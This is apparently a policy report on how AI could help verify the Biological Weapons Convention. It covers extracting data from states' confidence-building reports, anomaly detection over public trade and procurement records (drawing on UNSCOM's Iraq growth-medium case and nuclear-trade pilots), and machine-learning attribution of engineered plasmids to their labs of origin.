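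Next, a language model would extract the facts into a table, with a row for each facility in each year and columns for its name, address, funder, containment level and activities. Smith and colleagues expect language models to handle the mixture of scanned forms, electronic templates and free-text annexes. Every entry needs a page number and the exact words behind it, so that a person can quickly check whether the model copied a fact or filled a blank with a plausible guess.

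The program could then compare one year's table with the next. To do this, it would have to work out whether, for example, the "Central Veterinary Institute" and the "National Centre for Animal Health", listed at the same address, are the same place. Next, it would check the table against public records such as laws, budgets, procurement notices and scientific papers. It would draft a question about any discrepancies, and an official would decide whether to send it.

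Small extraction errors become more serious when the software compares years. If states list the same 1,000 laboratories two years in a row and the software misses a random 1 per cent of entries each year, about ten laboratories will seem to have closed and about ten others to have opened. An official can clear up each case in minutes by checking the two PDFs, but has to do so before writing to a foreign government.

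Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests adding a few computer-friendly fields to the forms, which would remove much of this work. The change is technically trivial, but it needs the agreement of governments that want other changes too. Russia, for example, wants a new form on states' military biological work in other countries. In February 2026 delegates could not agree even on whether to list past proposals for improving the forms, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). They provisionally agreed on their text on CBMs that August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but the agreement depends on the rest of the Working Group's report.

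Comparing the reports with public records is also contentious. In August 2025 delegates discussed whether the ISU should compile factual information from the reports. Switzerland wanted the ISU to analyse trends and problems as well as count submissions. Iran insisted that the information should not include open sources. The ISU cannot ignore that objection, although a government working alone can.

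### A laboratory that disappears

In a hypothetical case, a country has listed the Lake Institute on its form A for three years. The institute is a high-containment laboratory, funded by the health ministry, that studies haemorrhagic fevers. The report filed in April 2026 omits it. The software flags the omission and finds from public sources that the institute's scientists published only one paper in 2025, down from about ten a year, and that in June 2025 someone advertised a contract for new air filters at the same address.

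A suspicious analyst could conclude that the army has taken over the building, that the scientists have stopped publishing because their work is now secret, and that the filters show the laboratory is still running.

A renovation would explain the same facts just as well. The scientists could not have done experiments during the building work, the laboratory would have needed new filters, and there would have been no working high-containment unit to report. The institute may also have joined a university and appear on another page under a new name. Or a new official may have forgotten to include it; 42 per cent of the contact points in the ISU's poll had been preparing reports for only one or two years. Feakes told delegates that states fill in form 0 in different ways, and the official may have marked it to say that there was nothing new to declare and left out form A. In that case every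 laboratory in the country would be missing from the declaration, and a badly designed program would report that they had all closed.

A sensible draft question would point out that last year's report listed the institute and ask, without mentioning the army, whether it had closed, changed its name or stopped meeting the form's criteria. If the government replied that the building was under renovation until 2027, analysts could look for the institute in the report for that year.

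### Trying it on real reports

According to Smith and colleagues, nobody had used AI to support reporting under the BWC as of March 2026, though they presumably did not count the website's translation feature. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, said after Trump's speech that it was pursuing a pilot of methods for detecting high-risk or illicit biological activity, but did not say that the pilot would use CBMs. The closest practical experience comes from customs and financial regulation, where authorities already use software to organise many dissimilar documents and pick out cases for staff to examine.

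A test on CBMs would not be hard to arrange. Researchers could take 200 old reports, including bad scans and reports in all six languages, and have two people fill in the table by hand. They could then compare the results with the software's and count the laboratories it missed, the laboratories it added that were not in the reports, and the details it got wrong. If the software missed a laboratory this year, or added a false one last year, that laboratory would seem to have disappeared. A university could run the test without a government's help, because anyone can download the unrestricted reports by clicking on a country's name in UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions*.

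In February 2024, scientists from 32 countries met in Trieste to simulate a scientific advisory body for the treaty. They made a similar proposal for "sandboxes" in which organisations could try AI tools on real data, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024).

### Helping governments write the reports

AI could also help the official who compiles the report. Smith and colleagues describe a language model that runs on a government's own secure system and has access to the government's laws, laboratory licences and earlier reports. It would draft the tables and flag mismatches, such as a regulation that the report describes incorrectly. If the person who wrote last year's answer has left, the model could find that answer and the document it was based on. An official would still check and approve the result.

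This may do more for participation than analysis would. A third of the contact points in the ISU's poll spent more than two weeks on their report, and almost half said they needed guidance or substantial help. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that Bhutan told the Working Group the main obstacle was a lack of resources rather than of political will, and that other delegations agreed. Smith and colleagues also agree. But most of this evidence comes from governments that take part in the meetings, and Feakes acknowledged that the ISU had heard little from the absent ones about their reasons.

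Much of the increase in reporting so far has come from training. Since 2022 the ISU has held 55 training activities for 1,888 people, and the number of parties that have never filed a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Voluntary contributions from governments paid for most of this, and Feakes warned that the gains could be reversed if the money stopped. He also said that many contact points have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. Software cannot solve that problem, because a ministry can ignore a request however well it is drafted.

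Help with drafting makes a report easier to file, whereas analysis makes it riskier, because other states can question every extra detail. No government faces a penalty for staying silent, so one that dislikes the questions can report less the next year. The United States would do well to offer the drafting tool first. It already offers help with CBMs through the treaty's assistance database, as do Britain and Cuba, and could add the software to that offer.

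Smith and colleagues worry that automation will distance contact points from the data they submit and blur who is responsible for it. A fluent paragraph can also hide that nobody in the government knew the answer. Using AI to prepare reports also partly undermines using AI to check them, because once software has removed the contradictions from a report, software that looks for contradictions will find fewer of them, whether or not the government is honest.

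### Secret programmes and open states

A government with a secret weapons programme will leave it out of its report. Russia's delegation told the Working Group in August 2025 that the country had taken part in the exchange every year since it began in 1987. For the first five of those years, the Soviet Union was running its enormous weapons programme and denying it. If every report from that period left the programme out, comparing them year by year would not have revealed it.

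The analysis would also fall most heavily on the countries that disclose the most. Of the 113 reports, 74 are restricted, so a tool that used only public ones would cover 39 countries, about a fifth of the treaty's members. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that such a system would over-flag open, data-rich states, which are usually wealthier, and miss problems elsewhere. A government could reduce the bias by including the restricted reports, which it is entitled to read, but 76 parties submitted no report that year.

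Even among the states that file, the thorough ones would attract more questions. If 2 per cent of entries produce a discrepancy, a state that provides 200 facts can expect four questions, and one that provides ten will probably get none. A fairer system would show discrepancies as a share of entries, alongside blank forms and missing reports. It should not treat every blank as suspicious, because many governments lack the staff to fill in the forms. Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends offering those governments training and money.

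Inconsistencies and omissions can still justify a question under Article V, which does not require proof of a breach. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes giving the state notice of the concern, the reasoning behind it and time to reply in writing, with formal consultations only if doubts remain. It suggests testing this in a voluntary one-year pilot. An honest government could settle most questions with a short e-mail, while a dishonest one would have to refuse to answer or give a written explanation that a satellite photograph or a defector might later contradict.

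## Using AI to search public data for a hidden weapons programme

A government can leave a weapons programme out of its declarations, but the programme still needs equipment, staff and somewhere to work. Some of this leaves traces in open-source information, which anyone can read or buy. In 1993, when analysts mostly read such information on paper, the VEREX experts listed several kinds of it among their off-site measures. Software can search far more of it, and in more languages, but peaceful biology leaves the same traces.

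### What each kind of record can show

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests looking for a similar abrupt drop in biology papers, like the one in the Lake Institute example. The software matches different spellings of authors' names, then sorts the papers by topic and counts them by year. The usual innocent reason for a drop is probably that a grant ran out, or that a senior scientist moved and took the team along. Software can check for a move by looking for the missing authors at other institutions. If six of the eight now publish from a university in another city, the move explains most of the drop.

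Patents are less useful for finding a hidden weapons programme, because a government has no reason to patent a secret weapon and patent offices generally publish applications only after 18 months. Patents can show who has mastered a technique such as drying live bacteria, but the purpose is nearly always commercial, since companies sell dried bacteria as probiotics, feed additives and biological pesticides.

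Purchases are more direct evidence of what an institute is doing, and in many countries public institutes must advertise large purchases. A single tender for a fermenter means little, but a language model could read thousands of tenders, extract the item, size and delivery address from each, and find that a plant-disease institute had sought a large fermenter, a dryer and high-grade air filters in three separate notices in one year. The most likely explanation would be a new production line for vaccines or pesticides, which needs the same equipment. A military programme may not advertise its purchases, so tenders are most likely to expose a weapons programme that uses a civilian institute.

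Trade records cover private buyers as well. The most detailed are bills of lading, shipping documents that name the sender and recipient and describe the goods. Some countries release them, and data companies resell them. Software can merge different spellings of a company's name and map who buys from whom. Distributors cause many of the misleading patterns, because one firm may import for every hospital, brewery and university in a country and so appear to be stockpiling. The descriptions of goods are often vague too. The international customs system puts all prepared culture media under one heading, whether the buyer wants to grow bacteria or the animal cells used to make cancer drugs.

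A language model can compare the skills sought in job advertisements with each employer's public business to find mismatches that merit further checking, such as an animal-feed company seeking somebody with experience of testing aerosols on animals. But most vacancies arise because somebody has left, and recruitment sites copy one another's listings, so one vacancy can look like a hiring campaign.

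Satellite images show new buildings, fences, guard posts and storage bunkers. Image-recognition software compares pictures of a site taken on different dates and marks the changes, so analysts do not have to study thousands of unchanged roofs. The most common innocent explanation for these features is an ordinary high-containment laboratory, which also needs fences, guards and heavy ventilation. Satellite images cannot show which organism is in a fermenter.

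Analysts hope to combine several weak signals into strong evidence, which works only if the signals have separate causes. A company that builds a legitimate vaccine plant will buy fermenters, import growth medium, advertise for microbiologists and put up a fence in the same year. An AI system that treats these as four independent pieces of evidence will assign a very high probability to a weapons programme that does not exist. It would do better to look for facts that would be unexpected at a legitimate plant, such as years of operation without an application for a licence to sell a vaccine.

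### From a baseline to a ranked list

Anomaly detection turns these records into a list of cases for people to examine. It starts with a baseline, an estimate of what is normal for a particular facility or country. Suppose a plant that makes animal vaccines bought 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11 tonnes of growth medium in five successive years. The average is 10 tonnes, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly amount usually varies, is 1 tonne.

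Next, the software measures how far the new figure departs from the baseline:

score = (observed amount − expected amount) ÷ usual variation

If the plant buys 16 tonnes this year, its score is (16 − 10) ÷ 1 = 6, which is very high. But much of the skill in anomaly detection lies in choosing the right comparison, and the expected amount doesn't have to be the plant's own average. If an outbreak among cattle has pushed up purchases at similar plants by half, the expected amount should be 15 tonnes, and the score falls to 1.

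The software then ranks all the facilities by score. If the analysts have time for 20 cases a month, they take the top 20. For each one, an analyst first looks for an ordinary explanation, then for other records that could confirm it or rule it out. Most cases should end there, because unusual purchases are much more common than weapons programmes.

If a weapons programme was already running when a facility's records began, software that uses those records as its baseline will treat the programme's purchases as normal. It may also miss a programme that grows slowly. The alternative is to compare what a country buys with what its civilian economy could use, as UN inspectors did in Iraq.

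### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied. Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons programme, only a small military research project with ten staff.

In September 1991 UNSCOM inspectors visited Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said was for making animal feed from microbes, and disagreed about what they had seen. The team's debriefing report called the site "highly suspicious", but the summary of the inspection report found "absolutely no evidence" that it had taken part in a weapons programme. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, concluded in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that inspectors might have returned sooner if the summary had included the doubts.

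UNSCOM reviewed all its information in the autumn of 1994, according to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a chronology that the Federation of American Scientists compiled from UN documents. As part of the review, it tried to draw up a material balance for growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria grow. To do this, inspectors take the amount a country acquired, subtract what it used and what it still has, and ask about the rest.

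The United Nations (1995) published the figures in April 1995. They compare what a state import office separate from Iraq's hospitals bought in 1988, supposedly on their behalf, with what the hospitals needed to diagnose patients.

| | Hospital diagnosis | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Less than 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | Normally 0.1 to 1 kg | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
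| Types | Many | A few, which did not include the ones hospitals used most |

At the hospitals' rate of 200 kg a year, the imports would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, in which the hospitals could have used about 1,000 kg. Small packages matter because medium spoils quickly once opened. The types Iraq had bought were also suitable for producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, both of which its military had admitted studying.

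Iraq said the order had been a one-off mistake. Inspectors then found evidence of further purchases in large packages in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had meanwhile kept buying small amounts through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, but 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them after the war, along with the paperwork. Iraq also said that no drums had gone to any region without riots. Nobody had sent replacements to the looted hospitals, although plenty of medium remained in storage. Iraq produced documents showing deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

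Iraq had also bought four filling machines and a spray dryer, which it said were for a biological pesticide project that it had not previously mentioned. The dryer could make particles much finer than a pesticide needs. Iraq denied trying to order particularly virulent strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed the attempt.

UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government with its conclusions in February 1995. Iraq denied them, and its new declaration in March repeated the story about ten researchers. On 1 July it admitted that it had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but still denied having put them into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing growth medium.

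The rest came out because Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan in August. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had filed less than two weeks earlier and disclosed that it had filled weapons with biological agents. The evidence about growth medium had helped to force Iraq's first admission but had not been enough to force this one.

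### What the inspectors had

The inspectors compared figures for imports and hospital use, neither of which was public. A foreign government had told them about the imports, according to UNMOVIC, and so had former suppliers, according to a later United Nations (2003) report. The figure for hospital use came from Iraq, which the Security Council had obliged to answer. The inspectors could also enter warehouses to count drums, ask for the delivery papers and question the people named in them.

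UNSCOM analysed Iraq's declarations, inspected sites, interviewed staff, studied documents and asked other governments for information, according to its report circulated to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Public data can partly replace the information from other governments, but not the other methods. Iraq also had a reason to keep talking, because it wanted economic sanctions lifted. Even so, the United Nations (1995) noted that Iraq had mostly given new information about its missiles only when inspectors clearly had evidence from elsewhere.

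The 1988 shipments to Iraq are the best argument for searching public data. If a bill of lading had recorded them, software could have flagged them within days, because 39 tonnes was far more than Iraq's hospitals could use. A government would then have had a precise question for Iraq. But it could not have found out that 22 tonnes were still in storage, and it would have had no power to reject Iraq's story about riots.

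The same shipment might attract no attention in a country with a large drug industry. Biological programmes can also be cheap. UNMOVIC's *Overview of Iraq's Biological Weapons Activities* put the probable cost of Iraq's programme at tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for its chemical and missile programmes.

Inspectors with access to a site could also miss a programme. Iraq had also produced biological agents at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant in Al Dora, which a foreign company had built. Inspectors visited the plant between 1991 and 1995 and recognised that it could produce agents, but concluded that it was legitimate because its original design seemed unchanged. They did not question the staff about the plant's past or obtain the production log. Public records would have shown the equipment expected at a vaccine plant. Unusual purchases can reveal a programme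 that needs a lot of new material, but a programme that secretly uses an existing factory may not need to make any.

### Tests on nuclear trade

The closest thing to a real trial comes from the nuclear field. NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a non-profit that analyses data on conflict and crime, spent two years searching trade records for companies that supply nuclear weapons programmes. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes three versions of the search.

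Analysts did the first search largely by hand. They began with 55 organisations in Pakistan that the American or Japanese government had linked to the country's nuclear programme. Using about 36,000 shipment records, they identified the foreign companies that had sold to these organisations, then looked for other Pakistani buyers with the same suppliers and found 3,080 new names. C4ADS rated some companies as particularly risky, and the US Commerce Department later added at least six of those to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

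The second version used machine learning for a less ambitious task, recognising known companies under misspelled or abbreviated names. The model compared addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names. It roughly doubled the number of shipments linked to known companies, adding 12,000, and saved about 200 hours of work. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, it flagged 46. Analysts checked these in about an hour and found two false matches and several real ones that manual screening had missed.

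Only the third version looked for unknown companies by anomaly detection. It used an autoencoder, a program that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the record from them. The team trained it on shipments that did not involve companies with reported links to the weapons programme, so it became good at rebuilding records of ordinary trade. A badly rebuilt record was therefore unlike those in the training data. The team ran the program on 4.3 million rows of data and obtained 50 new leads. During the project, the Commerce Department listed at least four companies that the model had flagged.

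The model flagged a company that the manual search had missed because it had no recorded trade with any known company. The company was about half an hour's drive from a nuclear research laboratory and enrichment site. It had no visible presence online or in corporate registries, but it had imported lathes, valves, heat exchangers and measuring instruments. The United States later took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers, but the shipping descriptions were too vague to show whether the goods themselves needed an export licence.

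These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. Four companies out of 50 leads is 8 per cent, and Arterburn and colleagues do not report how many of the others were innocent. A place on the Entity List also reflects one government's decision and does not prove guilt. Since the team used American and Japanese lists to define suspicious trade, later American listings partly confirm that the software had learned what American officials find suspicious. Any undiscovered front company also appeared in the training data as an example of normal trade.

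A biological weapons programme would be harder to find this way. Arterburn and colleagues relied on nuclear programmes needing specialised goods from a limited number of suppliers, whereas fermenters and filters have many makers and customers. A search would also have few places to start, because there is no comparable list of companies known to supply biological weapons programmes. NTI's report *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* recommended using AI to look for signs of biological weapons work, but NTI's September 2025 statement on its own biological pilot gave no results.

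Other nuclear researchers have focused on people's skills. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (2023), from a US national laboratory, describes a system that combined nine streams of public data in several languages. It turned four terabytes of text and other material into a structured record of how nuclear expertise develops around the world. A similar record for biology would help analysts notice that a country had acquired a new skill, but would give them little evidence of what the country wanted it for.

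The International Atomic Energy Agency has gone furthest in making open-source work part of verification. In 2010 its leaders called for a system "fully driven by the use of all the safeguards-relevant information available". According to Arterburn and colleagues, the agency has since made significant progress, although limited resources and bureaucracy have held it back. Its analysts compare public information and satellite images with what states have declared about their nuclear material. If they find a contradiction, the agency can request access to the site under its agreements with most states. Outsiders cannot easily measure the results because the agency keeps its evaluations of individual countries confidential.

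### False and planted information

A government that expects others to search its records can add false ones. Iraq did this when it bought a fermenter for Al Hakam and named a different destination on the certificate. A rival government can also plant evidence against an innocent country. Generative AI has made both easier because it can produce a plausible company website, staff list or scientific paper in minutes.

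In *Evidence Poisoning*, the Dutch open-source investigator Nico Dekens argues that the greatest danger is false confirmation. An anonymous claim appears on social media, a low-quality website turns it into an article, other sites rewrite the article, and an AI tool reports that "several sources" agree. Analysts used to treat repetition as a reason for confidence, but Dekens warns that the repeated reports may now all come from one source.

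Unreliable public information was a problem for weapons inspectors before AI. The UN inspection body UNMOVIC found that much of the open-source information about Iraq's past weapons programmes was false, misleading or unsupported. In October 2002, nearly four years after inspectors had left Iraq, the US intelligence assessment *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* stated that Iraq had "invested more heavily in biological weapons" since they left. After the invasion, American investigators found no such weapons. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories had rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was repeated to the public by many officials and newspapers.

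One defence is to check a record's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. Dekens recommends finding the earliest known version of a claim, identifying who controls the account or website that published it, and saving a dated copy. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS want investigators to rely more on people who know the context and to work in ways that others can inspect. They make this case in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* (OSINT is short for open-source intelligence).

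The other defence is to look for sources that do not depend on one another, and the best are often records that the suspected government does not control. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches were involved in Iraq's weapons and missile purchases. Iraq could burn its own files but not those of foreign companies, so a supplier could contradict Iraq's denial about the anthrax strains. For the same reason, an exporter's customs record is a useful check on an importer's.

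Neither defence helps much when a record is missing. Arterburn and colleagues expect some governments to restrict their trade data or remove details from it, and suggest adding sources that are harder to manipulate, such as satellite images and ships' positions. A sudden gap in a country's data may be suspicious, but it may also have an innocent cause, such as a change of software at the customs office.

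Analysts can still use uncertain information if they state how uncertain it is. Dekens proposes grading a source's reliability separately from a claim's credibility, and UNMOVIC wished that inspectors in Iraq had used defined levels of confidence. An analyst might have high confidence that a factory bought a dryer, because the buyer's and seller's records match, but low confidence about what the dryer is for.

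## Using AI to detect engineered organisms and screen DNA orders

Someone who manages to get a sample from a laboratory can identify the microbe being grown there, which is impossible from public records. A testing laboratory can read the sample's DNA within a day or so, and software can then compare it with millions of known sequences. The uses for AI that DiNanno named included detecting biological incidents early, attributing them and screening orders for synthetic DNA, all of which involve biological material or sequences.

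Someone investigating a disease outbreak would want to know whether the outbreak is unusual, whether somebody engineered the microbe, and who made it. Each question needs its own evidence, because natural epidemics can be very unusual, a state can attack with a natural organism, and an engineered organism can escape from a laboratory doing lawful work.

### Is the outbreak unusual?

Health authorities use software to look for outbreaks. It estimates how many cases of a disease such as pneumonia a city should expect in a given week, based on earlier years and the season, and flags any excess. Language models let the software use doctors' notes and local news reports as well as coded statistics. Some authorities also sequence the DNA and RNA in sewage. A program can then detect that an unfamiliar sequence is becoming more common before any doctor has recognised a new disease.

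Health officials can detect an unusual number of cases without knowing the cause. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Officials noticed the outbreak quickly but blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate a year later, after the group's leader accused some of its members and the police searched its laboratory.

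The pattern of cases can be more informative than the number. In the early 1990s, American scientists investigated the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak by mapping where the victims had been on the likely day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the scientists had to rely on interviews with relatives and on notes that local pathologists had hidden. Software could now draw such a map in minutes, but a government concealing an outbreak could still withhold the data.

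Monitoring is also difficult when nobody is hiding anything. The Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing biological monitoring systems and describes where they failed.

### Was the organism engineered?

Software looks for signs of engineering by comparing an organism's genome with those of its natural relatives. It flags stretches of DNA that are unlikely to have got there by evolution, such as a gene from an unrelated species or one of the standard parts that laboratories use to switch genes on. In 2018 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding such tools under a programme called FELIX.

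It is easier to find such a part than to rule out engineering. Microbes exchange genes naturally, so an odd stretch of a genome may come from a wild relative that nobody has sequenced. A small change made in a laboratory can also look exactly like a natural mutation. In 2021 the US intelligence agencies had the complete genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, yet most of them concluded only with low confidence that it was probably not engineered, and two thought there was not enough evidence to say.

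Knowing whether an organism was engineered is also of limited use in judging compliance with the treaty. Drug companies use engineered bacteria to make insulin, and many vaccines contain engineered viruses. The Soviet anthrax from Sverdlovsk, by contrast, came from a weapons programme but seems to have been an ordinary strain. Researchers reconstructed its genome from victims' preserved tissue and reported in 2016 that they had found no sign of genetic engineering, so a detector of engineering would not have flagged it.

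### Who made it?

Genetic engineering attribution is the attempt to infer from a DNA sequence which laboratory probably designed it. Engineers can usually reach the same result in many ways. They choose which gene to use, which of several equivalent DNA sequences to encode it with, which promoter to use to turn it on and how to join the pieces. These choices reflect their training, habits and supplies. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) calls the choices together a "methodological signature".

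Nearly all the published work uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Scientists deposit their plasmids with Addgene, a non-profit repository in the United States, so that others can order copies. Addgene records who deposited each one, which gives researchers a large set of labelled examples for training a classifier.

Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, built their model in the following steps:

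1. They collected 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. Laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids went into a single category, "Unknown Engineered", which left 1,314 possible answers.
2. They set some of the plasmids aside for testing. Plasmids known to derive from one another stayed on the same side of the split, so that the model could not succeed by recognising a near-copy.
3. A program found 1,000 sequences of DNA letters that often occur together and treated each as a unit, rather as a language model divides text into fragments of words. Many of the longer units turned out to be pieces of familiar laboratory parts.
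4. A neural network read these units, along with a few simple facts such as the temperature at which the host organism grows and which antibiotics it resists. It gave each of the 1,314 categories a probability. Training adjusted the network to put more probability on the true laboratory.
5. Given a new plasmid, the finished model ranked all the categories from most to least likely.

The group tested the model on a plasmid from Edward Boyden's laboratory that had appeared after they downloaded their data. The model's top three predictions were Boyden's laboratory (44 per cent), "Unknown Engineered" (10 per cent) and a laboratory that does related work (4 per cent). The group then masked a few letters of the DNA sequence at a time to see how the probabilities changed, and found that several small choices about how to join and edit the genes had contributed to the prediction. For an older plasmid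 made from very common parts, the model gave about 25 per cent each to the correct laboratory and another that works on similar problems.

Nielsen and Voigt had already found in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (2018) that often no single feature identifies the laboratory. Their neural network relied on combinations of common design choices that few laboratories made together. In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (2021), Wang, Kille and colleagues used no machine learning and instead searched for stretches of DNA that matched those of known laboratories. Their method can show the matching stretches, which would help anyone who had to defend the result.

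The largest public test was a competition that the organisation altLabs held in 2020. More than 1,200 people from 78 countries registered, and 299 teams submitted predictions. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues reported the results in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (2022). In the table, top-1 accuracy is how often the true laboratory ranked first, and top-10 accuracy is how often it ranked in the top ten.

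| Work | Data | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 42,364 sequences, 2,230 laboratories | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 81,834 plasmids, 3,751 laboratories | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Addgene plasmids | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 81,833 plasmids, 3,751 laboratories | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | Same as above | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The winning model's results are impressive for a choice among 1,314 categories. But on the 11,351 plasmids in the final test, it ranked the wrong laboratory first about 2,050 times, and in about 580 of those cases the right one was not in its top ten.

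An investigator may find it more useful to rule laboratories out, so Crook and colleagues measured how long a list of laboratories has to be before it almost certainly includes the true source. The winner's list needed only 11 names for 95 per cent certainty. For 99 per cent, even the combined model needed 177, too many for a team to visit.

The probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 80 per cent. Alley and colleagues got their model to within 1.6 percentage points of this ideal, on average, though this made it slightly less accurate. Three of the four prizewinning models in the competition missed it by an average of 23.5 points, because the rules rewarded only the ranking. If a government relied on such a model to tell the Security Council it was "90 per cent sure", its actual chance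 of being right could be far from 90 per cent.

In a treaty dispute, the country that an engineered organism came from will probably matter more than the laboratory. Alley and colleagues also tested a simpler model that predicts the country. It distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84 per cent of the time. Among 33 foreign countries, it ranked the right one first 76 per cent of the time and in the top three 88 per cent of the time. Always guessing the three countries with the most deposits would have included the right one 47 per cent of the time. However, more than half the plasmids were American, and the model did worse on countries with few examples.

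### After the competition

These experiments are now several years old. In *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, Camargo, Soares and colleagues (2021) matched and even exceeded an earlier neural network's performance with a tenth of the data, which matters because few laboratories have deposited hundreds of plasmids. Crook and colleagues suggested trying transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers have improved so much since 2022 that repeating the competition would very probably produce higher scores.

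The US government has moved towards larger and messier data, for example in DARPA's prize contest. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, like the Pentagon, treat attribution as a form of deterrence.

Another approach is to label a design when somebody creates it. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept, SynthID Bio, that watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company could then check where an unfamiliar design came from. This should help honest customers show that their orders are legitimate, but a secret weapons programme has no reason to use software that watermarks its designs.

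### A secret laboratory is not in the training data

A classifier can choose only among the categories it has learned. A secret military laboratory does not deposit plasmids with Addgene, so the best available answer for its work would be "Unknown Engineered". A model that gave that answer less readily might instead name the known laboratory whose work looked most similar, possibly a university whose published parts the programme had used.

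Alley and colleagues came close to testing this with a plasmid they designed from parts that two other laboratories had published. The model assigned a probability of about 35 per cent to "Unknown Engineered", about 3 per cent to one of the two laboratories and 0.3 per cent to the other. When given short stretches of the plasmid, it linked some of them to the right laboratories. That could be a useful lead, but hundreds of laboratories may have ordered the same part.

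The material would also differ from the Addgene collection, which Crook and colleagues call a "highly simplified" version of the problem because it consists of broadly similar plasmids in a tidy database. A weapon would more likely be a whole bacterium or virus, whose genome mostly evolved naturally, and Alley and colleagues had not tested their model on those. They wrote that 70 per cent accuracy "is not conclusive on its own" and that investigators with such a tool should rely almost entirely on human expertise.

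If nobody engineered the organism, there are no design choices to detect, so investigators have to compare tiny differences between strains, for which they need reference samples. After somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, the FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and traced the spores to a flask at a US Army institute. The investigation took almost ten years and cost about $100 million, but the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish definitively where the spores had come from. Sequencing is far cheaper now, but an international body investigating a foreign army would lack the power the FBI had to demand samples.

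So attribution is most likely to succeed after, say, an accident at a known laboratory that has published a good deal. Against a state programme, it may be most useful for ruling out suspects. An innocent government could open its laboratories' sequence records to show that the organism did not resemble anything they had made.

### How the findings would enter an investigation

The most obvious place for these tools is the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the UN procedure for investigating alleged use of biological weapons. After a government reports an attack, the Secretary-General can send a team to interview patients and doctors, examine medical records, and take blood, tissue and environmental samples. The team has to seal each sample and record everyone who handles it. More than one laboratory should analyse each sample, so that no single government controls the result.

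The team would use AI after the laboratories had sequenced whatever they found. Software could identify the organism, compare it with known strains, look for signs of engineering and rank possible sources. If it listed ten laboratories in four countries, the team could ask those laboratories for reference samples and records, and compare the list with where the disease had appeared and who had been able to release it. The list would help the team decide whom to ask, but the case would still depend on the answers.

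Sequences have an advantage over intelligence reports because anyone can check them. The UN could give the same file to scientists in Beijing, Brasília and Washington to analyze with their own software. If three models trained on different data ruled out the same laboratories, the accused government would struggle to dismiss the result as an American fabrication.

The samples need to be just as open to checking. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, where villagers had described "yellow rain". An American laboratory reported fungal toxins in a few samples, but other laboratories mostly failed to find them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the yellow spots were full of pollen and were probably bee droppings. A UN team could not settle the question, and the United States never withdrew the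 accusation. Better software would not have helped much, because the dispute was about where the samples came from and whether the first laboratory's results were right.

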